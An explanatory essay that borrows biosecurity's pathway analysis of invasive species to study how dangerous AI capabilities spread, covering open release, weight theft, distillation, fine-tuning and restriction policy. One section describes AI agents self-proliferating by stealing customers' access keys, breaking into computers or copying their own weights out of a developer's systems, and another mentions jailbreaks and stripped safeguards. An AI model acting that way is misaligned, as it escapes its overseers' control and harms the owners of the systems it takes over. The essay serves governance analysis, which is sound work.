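# Pathway-based risk analysis for the uncontrolled spread of dangerous AI capabilities

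## How biosecurity manages entry pathways

Pathway-based risk analysis is a method for limiting the harm done by things that spread. The analyst studies the routes by which they arrive, rather than judging each arrival separately, and looks for places where someone could stop or slow them. The method comes from biosecurity, which aims to keep harmful organisms out of countries and ecosystems and to manage the ones that get in. Its usual subject is invasive species, which are plants, animals or microbes that people have moved outside their native range, where they do damage.

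The spread of dangerous AI capabilities raises a similar problem. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could use. Once one developer has built a system with a dangerous capability, others may get it by stealing the system, imitating it, or downloading it if the developer publishes it. It is hard to predict which capabilities will be dangerous, but easier to identify the routes by which they could spread. Biosecurity officials have faced the same difficulty for decades, and in a few cases researchers have measured how well they did.

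### From lists of species to pathways

The simplest tool in biosecurity is a list of species that nobody may import. A list works if someone already knows that a species is harmful, and that knowledge usually comes from a place the species has already invaded. Hulme (2021), in *Advancing One Biosecurity to Address the Pandemic Risks of Biological Invasions*, points out that by the time anyone can document the damage a species has done abroad, the species has already begun to spread internationally. The number of "emerging" alien species, those with no earlier record as aliens anywhere, is also rising, and these species can go on spreading while researchers collect the first data on them. Data are often missing even for species that settled abroad long ago. When researchers tried to score alien species on a standard scale of environmental harm, they lacked data for 18% of the plants and 70%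 of the birds.

A second difficulty is the number of species, as with the insects that live in timber and travel in pallets and crates. *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States* (Haack, Hardin and colleagues, 2022) reports about 15,000 known species in one beetle family and 36,000 in another, and most of them bore into wood. An inspector who finds a larva in a pallet can generally identify its family, less often its genus, and least often its species. A list of banned wood borers would therefore be very long, and inspectors at the port could seldom apply it. A rule that exporters must heat the wood can be applied without listing or identifying the insects.

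Canavan, Avery and colleagues observe in *Primary and secondary invasion pathways* that the ways into a country are often well defined, while the species that arrive by them can be highly unpredictable. This is the main argument for controlling pathways, and it holds if many future invaders are unexpected, even if some are not.

*One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health* (Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues, 2025) gives prohibited species lists as an example of current biosecurity practice and pathway management as one of biosecurity's major concerns. A list makes sense for a species that people know to be dangerous and can recognise, and pathway control catches some of what the list misses.

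### Six classes of pathway

In 2008 the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues sorted the pathways into six classes, roughly in order of how much people are involved in the movement. The examples below come from Canavan and colleagues.

| Class | How the species arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | People introduce it on purpose | Plant traders took lantana, an ornamental shrub, from the Americas to Africa and Asia |
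| Escape | People keep it in captivity or cultivation, and it gets out | Carp brought to the United States for fish farming in the 1970s reached natural waterways |
| Contaminant | It travels in or on goods that people are shipping | Red imported fire ants came to the United States in the soil of agricultural shipments in the 1930s |
| Stowaway | It travels on the vehicle or vessel | Zebra mussels crossed the Atlantic in ships' ballast water and reached the Great Lakes in the 1980s |
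| Corridor | It moves by itself along something people have built | Aquatic species spread through canals |
| Unaided | It spreads naturally from a place where it is already alien | Fire ant colonies float to new ground on floodwater |

The classes are useful because each points to a different person who could act. An importer decides on a release, a fish farmer can prevent an escape, and a shipping company controls its ballast water. With unaided spread there may be nobody to regulate. (A developer that publishes an AI model makes a release in much the same sense.)

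The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, endorsed the framework in 2014 and encouraged member countries to use it when they identify, assess and rank their pathways. A specialist group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature had worked with several research bodies to compare existing classifications and look for standard terms that would work worldwide, according to the Convention's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management*. The resulting scheme divides the six classes into 44 subcategories. Its use is voluntary under the Convention's decision. The treaty's members went further in the Kunming-Montreal framework of 2022, which set a target of halving the rate of introductions by 2030, partly by identifying and managing pathways.

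### Stages of an invasion

An invasion has four stages: arrival, establishment, spread and impact. A species arrives when it reaches a new region alive, and establishes when it breeds well enough there for the population to last without newcomers. The impact may come years after the arrival. Many species that arrive never establish, so a count of arrivals overstates the number of invasions.

Prevention before or at the border is often cheapest, because later stages of an invasion are harder to detect and reverse. When officials discovered Asian longhorned beetles in South Carolina in 2020, the infestation was at least seven years old.

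Whether an arrival leads to an established population depends a good deal on propagule pressure: the number of organisms arriving and how often they arrive. Haack and colleagues illustrate this with the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle that kills ash trees. A pallet made entirely of heavily infested wood could hold 38 larvae. A long shipping container takes 44 pallets, so at worst it could bring in 44 × 38 = 1,672 larvae. Now suppose that only one pallet is infested and that treatment has killed 95% of the larvae in it. About two remain. An inspector would record both containers simply as "infested". (The comparison changes two things at once, it should be said. If all 44 pallets were infested and treatment killed 95% of the larvae, about 84 would survive.)

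A simple model shows why the numbers matter. Suppose each larva has an independent chance *p* of founding a lasting population. The chance that at least one out of *N* larvae succeeds is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in a thousand (a figure chosen only for illustration), 1,672 larvae have an 81% chance of starting an invasion and two larvae have a 0.2% chance. Halving 1,672 to 836 lowers the chance only to 57%, whereas going from two larvae to one cuts it almost exactly in half. So a control that stops half of the arrivals reduces the chance of invasion by a much larger proportion on a pathway with few arrivals than on one with many. When real insects are few, their chance of starting an invasion is even lower than the formula gives, because two beetles in a new country still have to find each other.

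### Primary and secondary pathways

The model treats an arrival as a single event at a border, but in practice the species keeps moving afterward. Canavan and colleagues call a pathway primary if it carries a species across a political or natural boundary into a new region, and secondary if it carries the species onward within that region. The Asian longhorned beetle reached North America and Europe by a primary pathway, in wooden packing material. Its secondary spread was by flight and in firewood, pallets and construction debris, and each new infestation could seed others.

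Whether a pathway is primary or secondary depends on the boundary being considered. A beetle that crosses from one EU country to another has taken a primary pathway into the second country, but a secondary pathway within the EU. Canavan and colleagues accept this, and offer the distinction as a rule of thumb for deciding who should act where.

Secondary pathways often determine how fast an invasion spreads. The spongy moth in North America moves about 2.5 kilometres a year as its larvae drift on silk threads in the wind. When people carry its egg masses on vehicles, outdoor equipment and firewood, it can spread more than 20 kilometres a year. Onward transport can begin before a species has established anywhere. In 2021 American officials found zebra mussels in ornamental balls of algae that suppliers had shipped from Ukraine to pet shops across the United States. The retail network had distributed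 the mussels widely before any got into a lake.

Regulation covers this second kind of movement poorly. A 2016 United States executive order defines a pathway by movement into a new ecosystem and does not distinguish the two kinds. The European Union's 2014 regulation mentions both introduction and spread. According to Canavan and colleagues, neither gives clear guidance on managing secondary pathways. The reasons are partly practical. Primary pathways run through seaports and airports, where one national agency can station inspectors, while secondary pathways include garden plant swaps, online marketplaces and an estimated 11 million recreational boat trips a year on the Great Lakes. Responsibility for secondary pathways is divided among states, counties and private landowners. Records are also sparse, so researchers rarely know which secondary pathway contributes most to the spread of a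 given species.

Border controls don't stop every introduction. New alien species are establishing at a rising rate worldwide, with no sign of levelling off, despite growing border measures. Most introduced species also occupy only a small part of the range they could fill, so much of their spread can still be prevented. Some ecologists argue that secondary pathways need not be a priority if border controls prevent introductions, but that would hold only if the controls were near perfect. How much money should move from the border to the interior is less clear. Hardly anyone has separated the costs of secondary spread from those of first introductions, so that part of the case rests on examples like the moth.

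### A measured case: treating wood packaging

Wood packaging is one of the few pathways for which researchers have inspection data from before and after a major control took effect. In 2002 the members of the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty on plant pests, adopted a standard called ISPM 15. Under it, exporters must pack goods in wood that has been either fumigated with methyl bromide or heated until its core has stayed at 56°C for 30 minutes. A stamp on the wood identifies the country, the treatment facility and the treatment, and inspectors in the importing country check for it.

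This is a good example of a chokepoint, a place on a pathway where so few actors are involved that someone could block or slow passage. Thousands of insect species and hundreds of kinds of cargo pass through one industrial step. That step also comes before export, where Hulme thinks more of the effort belongs.

The United States phased the rule in between September 2005 and July 2006. Haack, Britton and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15*, compared infestation rates before and after. They used data from a Department of Agriculture programme that inspects randomly selected shipments and records both clean and infested ones. Most port records omit clean shipments, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. The researchers excluded Canada, which was exempt, and China, whose packaging the United States had regulated since 1998. They ran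 the comparison with and without Mexico, the largest source of records, and tried both the start and the end of the phase-in as the dividing line.

| Dividing date | Mexico | Infested before | Infested after | Fall | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | included | 0.190% | 0.115% | 39% | 0.111 |
| September 2005 | excluded | 0.246% | 0.117% | 52% | 0.067 |
| July 2006 | included | 0.171% | 0.110% | 36% | 0.124 |
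| July 2006 | excluded | 0.199% | 0.115% | 42% | 0.127 |

Infestation fell by 36–52%, from roughly 0.2% of shipments to 0.1%. The last column gives the probability of a fall at least this large if the rule had done nothing. Haack and colleagues set their significance threshold at 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05. Only one of the four comparisons meets it, and none would meet 0.05. Significance is hard to reach because infested shipments are rare. The first row has 12 out of 6,327 before the rule and 24 out of 20,858 afterwards.

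These data are better at ruling out a very large effect than at confirming a moderate one. If the rule had cut infestation by 90%, the comparison would have had at least a 95% chance of detecting it. For a 50% cut, the chance was between 38% and 62%, depending on the countries included and the significance threshold. The drafters of the standard hoped to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests concerned, but the inspection figures show no reduction close to that. In 2009 the treaty's members reworded the goal as a significant reduction.

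The true effect may still be larger than the table shows. New Zealand, Australia and the European Union adopted the rule before or around the time the United States did, and many exporters had probably switched to treated pallets by 2003, when the data begin. A New Zealand survey from 1989–1991 found live insects in 4.3% of shipments with wood packaging. A rate of 0.1% is about 97% lower. But this compares two countries more than a decade apart, with other regulations introduced in between, so the fall can't all be attributed to ISPM 15. The inspectors also recorded only whether a shipment was infested. If treatment killed most but not all of the larvae in a pallet, propagule pressure would have dropped sharply without changing the recorded infestation rate.

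Two other features of the study may make the rule look more effective than it was. For the period after the rule took effect, the researchers counted only shipments with stamped wood, which leaves out the roughly 7% that arrived without a proper stamp. The study also had no comparison group of similar countries where the rule did not apply, so its result includes the effects of anything else that changed around 2005.

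Haack and colleagues list several possible reasons why live insects turn up in stamped wood. Some species may survive the heat, which the drafters chose to target one particular nematode (a microscopic worm). A badly placed temperature probe can lead a kiln operator to stop too early. Insects can colonise the wood after treatment, particularly if it still has bark on it. Some companies also stamp wood they never treated.

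The later analysis by Haack and colleagues, which extends the series to 2020 and includes China again, is less encouraging. The infestation rate was 0.34% in 2003–2004, a figure based on only 12 detections. It dropped to 0.13% during the phase-in, then rose to 0.18% in 2007–2009 and 0.22% in 2010–2020. The 2010–2020 rate was 36% below the 2003–2004 rate, a difference just short of significance even at the looser threshold. The rate fell by 85% for packaging from Mexico. It did not change significantly for packaging from China or for packaging in sea containers generally, where it went from 0.40% to 0.37%. A requirement to strip the bark, added in 2009, roughly halved the share of packaging with bark on it, but the overall infestation rate did not fall.

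The volume of containers entering the United States rose by 68% between 2003 and 2020. If the number of shipments with wood packaging grew at the same rate, slightly more infested shipments arrived per year than before the rule, despite the 36% lower infestation rate. The 2014 paper had estimated that about 13,000 infested containers were still arriving each year, assuming 13 million containers with wood packaging and an infestation rate of 0.1%.

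Few new wood-boring insects seem to have reached the next stage of invasion, establishment, in the United States in the decade before 2022. Haack and colleagues take this as a hint that the rule is helping, perhaps because the shipments that are still infested contain fewer insects. But a young infestation can go unnoticed for years, so the count may still rise.

### Terms from AI

When applied to AI, the method mostly concerns large language models, which are programs that produce text, computer code or actions in response to instructions. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through services that its developer runs or licenses.

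Using a model through such a service is called hosted access. The user sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's computers, and the user receives only the answer. The provider can therefore monitor requests and block users.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which gives the new model some of the other's abilities without copying its weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it costs little compared with the original training.

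Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are part of the model, such as the refusals its developer trained into it. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, are part of the service around the model, so they don't come with downloaded weights.

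## The pathways by which AI capabilities spread

To tell primary from secondary pathways in AI, an analyst first has to choose a boundary, and the obvious one is the developer that first had the capability. A primary pathway then carries the capability from that developer to somebody else, and a secondary one carries it onward. (A government might prefer its own border. If an American criminal steals weights from an American company, the capability has left the company but not the country.)

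### Matching the biological classes

No published study seems to have applied the whole invasive-species method to AI, including its pathway classes, stages of invasion, propagule pressure and secondary spread. Most work that joins the two fields applies AI to invasion biology. For example, Fenollosa and Salguero-Gomez, in *AI and Big Data for invasion biology*, review how AI can help people detect invasive species and forecast their spread. Two papers do apply parts of ecology to AI. *Model Medicine* (2026) proposes a "model epidemiology" and a "model ecology", but describes the first as "largely conceptual". Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, work out the mathematics of one effect from population biology for AI systems that increase their own numbers.

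The matches in the table below therefore follow from the biological definitions, and nobody has tested them.

| Biological class | AI pathway | How someone new gets the capability | Kind of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Open release | The developer publishes the weights | Primary |
| Escape | Weight leak or theft | Someone copies weights that the developer meant to keep | Primary |
| Contaminant | Distillation | Someone trains a model on another model's answers | Primary from a closed model, secondary from an open-weight one |
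| Stowaway | Fine-tuning of a released model | Someone downloads a general model and trains it further for a harmful task | Secondary |
| Corridor | Independent development | Another developer builds the capability from published methods and purchased chips | Primary |
| Unaided | A model copying itself | The model installs copies on other computers | Primary if it leaves its developer this way, otherwise secondary |

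Of the pathways by which invasive species spread, release, escape and contaminant apply best to AI. The Convention on Biological Diversity groups these three together because they depend on the transport of a commodity, and AI models are commodities too. Its definition of escape includes "accidental or irresponsible release" from confinement, so it covers weights leaked by an employee as well as weights stolen by a burglar. In distillation, the commodity is the model's answers, and the capability travels with them as a contaminant would. This comparison works only from the seller's side, because a distiller buys the answers to get the capability, whereas an importer of pallets doesn't want the beetles in them.

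The analogy with stowaway species is looser. A general-purpose model can carry a latent ability to do harm, much as a ship carries mussels on its hull, and fine-tuning may bring that ability out. But fine-tuning happens after the model has spread, and it can also give the model abilities it did not have before.

Independent development fits the biological analogy worst, because nothing travels from the first developer. Published research and commercial chips act somewhat like a canal, but convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve the same trait, is probably a better comparison. Independent development still belongs in the table because an actor who builds a capability has it just as surely as one who steals it, and the first developer's security measures can't prevent that.

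### Spread after release

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer update the safeguards on their copies or withdraw them, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what people can then do with the model: fine-tune it for another purpose, merge it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that uses software tools, and pass on the result. They don't need the developer's cooperation for any of this, and the developer may never find out.

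Each modified copy can become a new source. Thousands of variants with their safeguards removed already circulate, according to the *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Websites that host models distribute them widely, usually without knowing what a particular model can do, roughly as pet shops spread zebra mussels in balls of algae. These sites can also remove models, but they act late. Users of one such site, Hugging Face, downloaded GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, nearly 1,500 times before the site removed it.

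### Models that copy themselves

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses the term "self-proliferation" for when an AI system copies itself, including its weights and supporting software, outside its local environment. A malicious person could start the process, or the model could start it without being told to.

Crawley and Tanaka consider several ways a group of AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks using software tools) could add members. The group could steal paying customers' access keys and run more copies of a hosted model, which the provider can still shut off. It could break into computers and install an open-weight model, which is secondary spread from someone's earlier release. Or it could copy its own weights out of its developer's systems, which would be a primary pathway if those weights were closed.

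Whether the group then grows depends on gains and losses. Suppose that in each round of attempts the group loses a fraction μ of its members, for instance because defenders find them, and that a successful attempt adds κ new agents per existing agent. If the agents work alone and each succeeds with probability *q*, the group grows only when

κ*q* > μ

The minimum *q* does not depend on the group's size. In a hypothetical example, if the group loses 10% of its members per round and a success adds one agent for every two existing members, *q* must exceed 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%.

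If the agents work together on one attempt, their chance of success rises with group size. Ten agents might succeed 10% of the time and a hundred of the same agents 30% of the time. The ten would then die out and the hundred would multiply. Ecologists call this threshold a strong Allee effect. The two beetles face a version of it when they have to find each other in a new country. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safety test on a small group cannot show that a larger group would stay contained.

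They present this as a toy theory, not a forecast. It assumes that the group never runs short of computers to take over and that the fraction lost stays the same as the group grows. But a larger group would probably be easier to spot, which would raise that fraction.

### Earlier lists

The first taxonomies of AI proliferation were short. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) names two mechanisms, open-sourcing and theft. Both matter because the most advanced models took tens of millions of dollars to train, but running a trained model is vastly cheaper, so many more people could misuse one than could make one. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* names the same two mechanisms and defines proliferation to cover only free access and leaked or stolen models.

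That leaves out anyone who gets a capability without getting the original weights, as happened in one of the think tank's own examples. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent under $600 to make a model called Alpaca. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a model from Meta, on text that an OpenAI model had produced, without OpenAI's weights ever leaving the company.

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats proliferation, diffusion and release methods as a single factor. This suits the paper's question of whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, but it doesn't distinguish between the people who could block each route.

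*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the most elaborate list, whose five items form the acronym SHADOW. Kembery worries that governments had based their AI rules on computing power because they assumed that a dangerous model needs a huge, visible data centre. The last column below matches each item to the pathways in the earlier table.

| SHADOW item | Meaning | Pathways it mainly helps |
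|---|---|---|
| Small models | Models that need much less computing power to train and run | Independent development, fine-tuning |
| Hidden models | Models that regulators don't know about or can't reach | None directly, but all become harder to watch |
| Augmented models | Existing models that someone improves by fine-tuning, merging or better prompting | Fine-tuning, distillation |
| Decentralized processes | Training or running a model on many scattered computers | Independent development, fine-tuning |
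| Open-weight models | Models that anyone may download | Open release |

Only the last item is a route in the biosecurity sense. The others are better understood as conditions that make the routes faster or harder to see. Kembery concedes that hidden models are "not a technological pathway per se", and the list has no separate entry for theft. On small models, Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or by half every six months. At that pace, independent development keeps getting easier even if nobody leaks anything. The evidence on decentralized computing was much thinner in 2024, when one marketplace offered 85 high-end chips and a middling AI company might own 5,400.

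Kembery also suggests a "high water mark" as a better image than a frontier. Older models stay in use below the mark, and someone may later improve one enough to make it dangerous.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, comes closest to a plain list of routes: independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, rival or foreign releases, and access bought through intermediaries. The pathway table omits the last route because the buyer can use the model but doesn't possess it, and the provider can cut off the intermediary. Commey includes it because the paper examines when a given actor can first use an adequate substitute, meaning a model good enough for the task at hand, whether or not it equals the best. For example, a model may be adequate for finding software flaws but unable to carry out a break-in alone.

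### Adding the pathways together

An actor needs only one working pathway to obtain a capability. Commey uses this to derive an expected delay from a list of pathways.

Give pathway *j* a rate λⱼ, the chance per unit of time that it delivers an adequate substitute to the actor. If the rate is constant, the chance that this pathway has delivered nothing by time *t* is e^(−λⱼ*t*), and the mean wait is 1/λⱼ. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. If the pathways are also independent, the chance that none of them has delivered is the product of the separate chances:

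e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*) × … = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)*t*)

This is the formula for a single pathway whose rate is the sum of all the rates. So the rates add, and the mean wait for the first delivery is

1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Suppose an actor could gain a capability through four pathways, with these invented yearly rates: theft 0.1, independent development 0.4, distillation 0.5 and open release by a rival developer 1.5. The rates add up to 2.5 a year, which gives a mean wait of 0.4 years.

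| Pathways closed | Sum of remaining rates | Mean wait | Chance of still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 8% |
| Theft | 2.4 | 5.0 months | 9% |
| Independent development | 2.1 | 5.7 months | 12% |
| Distillation | 2.0 | 6.0 months | 14% |
| Theft, independent development and distillation | 1.5 | 8.0 months | 22% |
| Rival open release | 1.0 | 12 months | 37% |

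Closing the fastest pathway here gains more time than closing the three others together. Perfect security against theft gains about six days.

Closing theft can still matter, because the value of closing one pathway depends on which others are open. If open release and distillation were already closed, the remaining rates would be 0.1 and 0.4 and the mean wait would be 24 months. Closing theft would then add six months to the wait, bringing it to 30 months, compared with the six days it adds when open release and distillation are still open.

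The rates also differ by actor. An intelligence agency might be able to use all four pathways, while a lone criminal can neither steal weights from a well-guarded company nor pay for a large distillation run, and so depends almost entirely on what others publish. Commey assigns separate rates to attackers and defenders, and the paper's argument about open release depends on which is higher. Nobody has measured any of these rates. Commey's figure for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year (a mean wait of about 12.6 months), is an illustrative assumption.

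### Where the sum goes wrong

The formula assumes that the pathways are independent, but in practice spread through one makes spread through others more likely. Alpaca combined two pathways. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller distilled models. Kembery describes a "slipstream effect", in which each advance at the frontier improves the smaller models behind it, for example because their makers train them on the better model's answers.

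Closing one pathway may therefore slow another. Suppose that rivals could make a third of their releases in the example, 0.5 of the 1.5 a year, only by distilling the closed model. Stopping distillation then removes 1.0 a year from the sum instead of 0.5, and the mean wait becomes 8 months instead of 6, so the simple sum undervalues the control.

Actors also do not acquire capabilities independently of one another. An open release reaches everyone on the same day, whereas a theft gives the capability only to the thief, at least at first. Commey's model excludes such common shocks, so it can describe how long one actor waits but is a poor guide to how many actors will have the capability by a given date.

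Rates aren't constant either. Under the formula, an actor who has been trying for ten months is as likely to succeed in the coming week as one who has just begun. But a distiller needs time to collect answers and train a model, and a thief needs time to plan, so the rate should start near zero and rise. Falling training costs push it up further. If so, the formula overstates the risk in the first weeks and understates it in later months.

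Many pathways also have several steps, whose durations add up. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, eleven days after it began offering the model as a hosted service. The company recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips linked together. In the terms of invasion biology, a download by somebody without that equipment is an arrival without establishment. Smaller versions, rented hardware or a better-equipped partner may allow that person to run the model later.

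The most awkward problem for anyone hoping to close a pathway is that a blocked actor can switch to another. Commey's model includes a simple form of this, in which each actor chooses how much effort to spend on getting a substitute. The best effort *e* satisfies

*ce* = *vk* / (λ + ρ)²

where *v* is the value of access to the actor, *k* is how much each unit of effort raises the actor's total rate λ, *c* sets the cost of effort, and ρ is the rate at which the actor discounts the future. If a control lowers λ, the right-hand side grows and more effort becomes worthwhile. But *e* can settle at a higher level only if λ settles at a lower one. The extra effort thus makes up for part of the lost rate and never for all of it, at least in this model. In the worked example, if closing rival releases led the actor to put more into distillation and raised that rate from 0.5 to 0.8, the mean wait would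 be 9.2 months. That is nearly double the original 4.8, but short of the 12 months that the simple sum gives.

### Limits of the analogy

When an AI developer tightens one route, people may study the change and try the next, whereas beetles don't respond to a wood treatment rule by looking for untreated pallets. Biosecurity has some experience with people who adapt in this way, such as smugglers and plant collectors, but the wood packaging figures come from a pathway where nobody was trying to get the insects in.

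Copying is the second large difference. As Commey notes, one person's use of a set of weights leaves just as much for everyone else, and anyone with a copy can send it around the world. This undoes much of the reasoning about propagule pressure: most single larvae fail to found a population, but a single copy of a model's weights can be enough. In February 2023 Meta began to give LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A control that stops 95% of attempts to copy a model may still buy time, since the one success may come later, but it doesn't make that success any smaller. (Groups of self-copying agents could be an exception, if Crawley and Tanaka are right that small groups die out.)

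Biologists also rarely have to ask whether the emerald ash borer benefits anyone. The question does arise for ornamental plants and farmed fish, and it arises constantly for AI, because attackers and the people who repair flaws use the same skill to find them. *MAIAM* opposes releasing the weights of the most powerful models, but grants that open weights let people run models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, reproduce research and audit models independently. A longer mean wait in the formula is simply a gain when a beetle is spreading, but with an AI capability it also delays people who would have used it well.

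## The case for restricting the pathways

Supporters of restriction accept delays to good uses in order to slow the spread of a few capabilities, chiefly those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Many of them do not object to open-weight models in general. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, its chief executive Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever advocating a ban on all open-weight models.

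### Mistakes that nobody can undo

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, inside the United States or abroad. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could obey the order only because the models were closed.

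*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls published weights "irreversibly proliferated", and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise stresses that nobody can recall them. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, so a developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait and test it.

A small calculation shows how strong the reason is. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the net loss from publishing a dangerous model, and *d* the benefit lost by publishing a safe one late. Suppose that testing during the delay catches a dangerous model with probability *s*. Waiting is then the better choice if

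*psL* > (1 − *p*)*d*

The left side is the expected loss prevented by waiting, and the right side is the expected benefit lost by waiting. With invented values of *L* = 1,000, *d* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, waiting is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. If the developer instead hosts the model and can withdraw it after a tenth of the damage has occurred, *L* drops to 100 and the threshold rises to about 17%. A developer can therefore reasonably take risks with a hosted model that it shouldn't take with published weights.

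One weakness of the calculation is that *L* should count only the harm this particular release would add. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model next month, waiting prevents about a month of harm.

### Safeguards that depend on hosting

Anthropic has blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). It could block them only because it hosts the models.

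Monitoring is useful even if it usually fails. Suppose that planning an attack takes 30 sessions with a model and that the provider has a 10% chance of noticing each time. The attacker's chance of getting through all 30 unnoticed is 0.9^30, or about 4%. This estimate favors the provider, since a careful attacker would spread the work over many accounts. But if the attacker has downloaded the weights, the provider has no chance of noticing.

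Refusals trained into the weights do remain when a model is copied, but developers differ in how much they train in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused no tasks in offensive hacking or in areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. This gap reflects Z.ai's choices as well as the openness of its model, because developers can train refusals into open-weight models too, although users can later remove them.

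Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Another of his reasons is that attackers adapt faster than their victims; a hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) for closed models from xAI and Google, though the developers can at least patch these models afterwards. MacCarthy (2026) adds in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that people can strip safety features from closed systems through distillation or fine-tuning, and concludes that removable safeguards do not justify exempting open-weight models from government testing.

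### What a delay is worth

Many supporters of restriction expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually. They still want to delay the spread, partly to prevent the attacks these capabilities would make possible in the meantime, and partly to allow time to build defences. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) points out that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build.

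Suppose defences against some attack will be ready in three years and attackers will have the capability in six months. Society is then exposed for two and a half years. Delaying the attackers by another six months cuts the exposure by a fifth, even though they eventually get the capability. This assumes somebody is building the defences in the meantime.

The delay is likely to be longest for people with little skill or money, because they have few other pathways. A criminal might have an acquisition rate of 1.5 a year from open releases, as in the earlier example, and only 0.05 a year from everything else. The mean wait is then 7.7 months with open releases and 20 years without them. The actual wait without them would be shorter than 20 years, because falling training costs would raise the other rates long before then.

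However, if a thousand such criminals are trying independently, their combined rate without open releases is still 50 a year, so the first succeeds after about a week on average. Restriction would thus greatly reduce the number of people with the capability, but it would not delay the first one much. This helps a lot against ransomware, where the damage grows with the number of gangs, but much less against an engineered pandemic, which a single group could start.

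### Who wants which measures

*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, and developers to secure their models' weights well enough to keep them from terrorists. They would also rule out publishing the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

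Anthropic favours rules that tighten as capabilities grow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company at first supported only transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and badly aimed rules could have missed the worst of them. By June 2026 Amodei wanted rules closer to aviation regulation, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei thinks even stricter rules may be necessary if models come to threaten humanity as a whole.

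The Anthropic framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That leaves out a small company that cheaply distils or fine-tunes a dangerous model. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and suggests that a capability-based threshold may make sense as training gets cheaper. The bar for blocking a model is also high. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a confidential draft from the company sets it at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

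Critics suspect that supporters of restrictions are acting out of self-interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. The suspicion is fair in Anthropic's case, since it sells access to closed models. It is harder to justify for SaferAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants much stricter controls than Anthropic does.

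*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at that institute (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), contains the fullest list of measures. It describes 35 that governments could use to halt dangerous AI work, from tracking chip shipments to monitoring key researchers. Six are specifically for limiting proliferation. The table gives the paper's grade for the technical readiness of each of these six and adds the pathway that the measure would mainly narrow.

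| Measure | Pathway | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from theft and leaks | Leak or theft | Medium |
| Keep important training methods secret | Independent development | Medium |
| Give controlled access to a limited set of users | Open release, distillation | High |
| Limit the release of high-risk models | Open release | High |
| Build models that run only on specific hardware | Leak or theft | Low |
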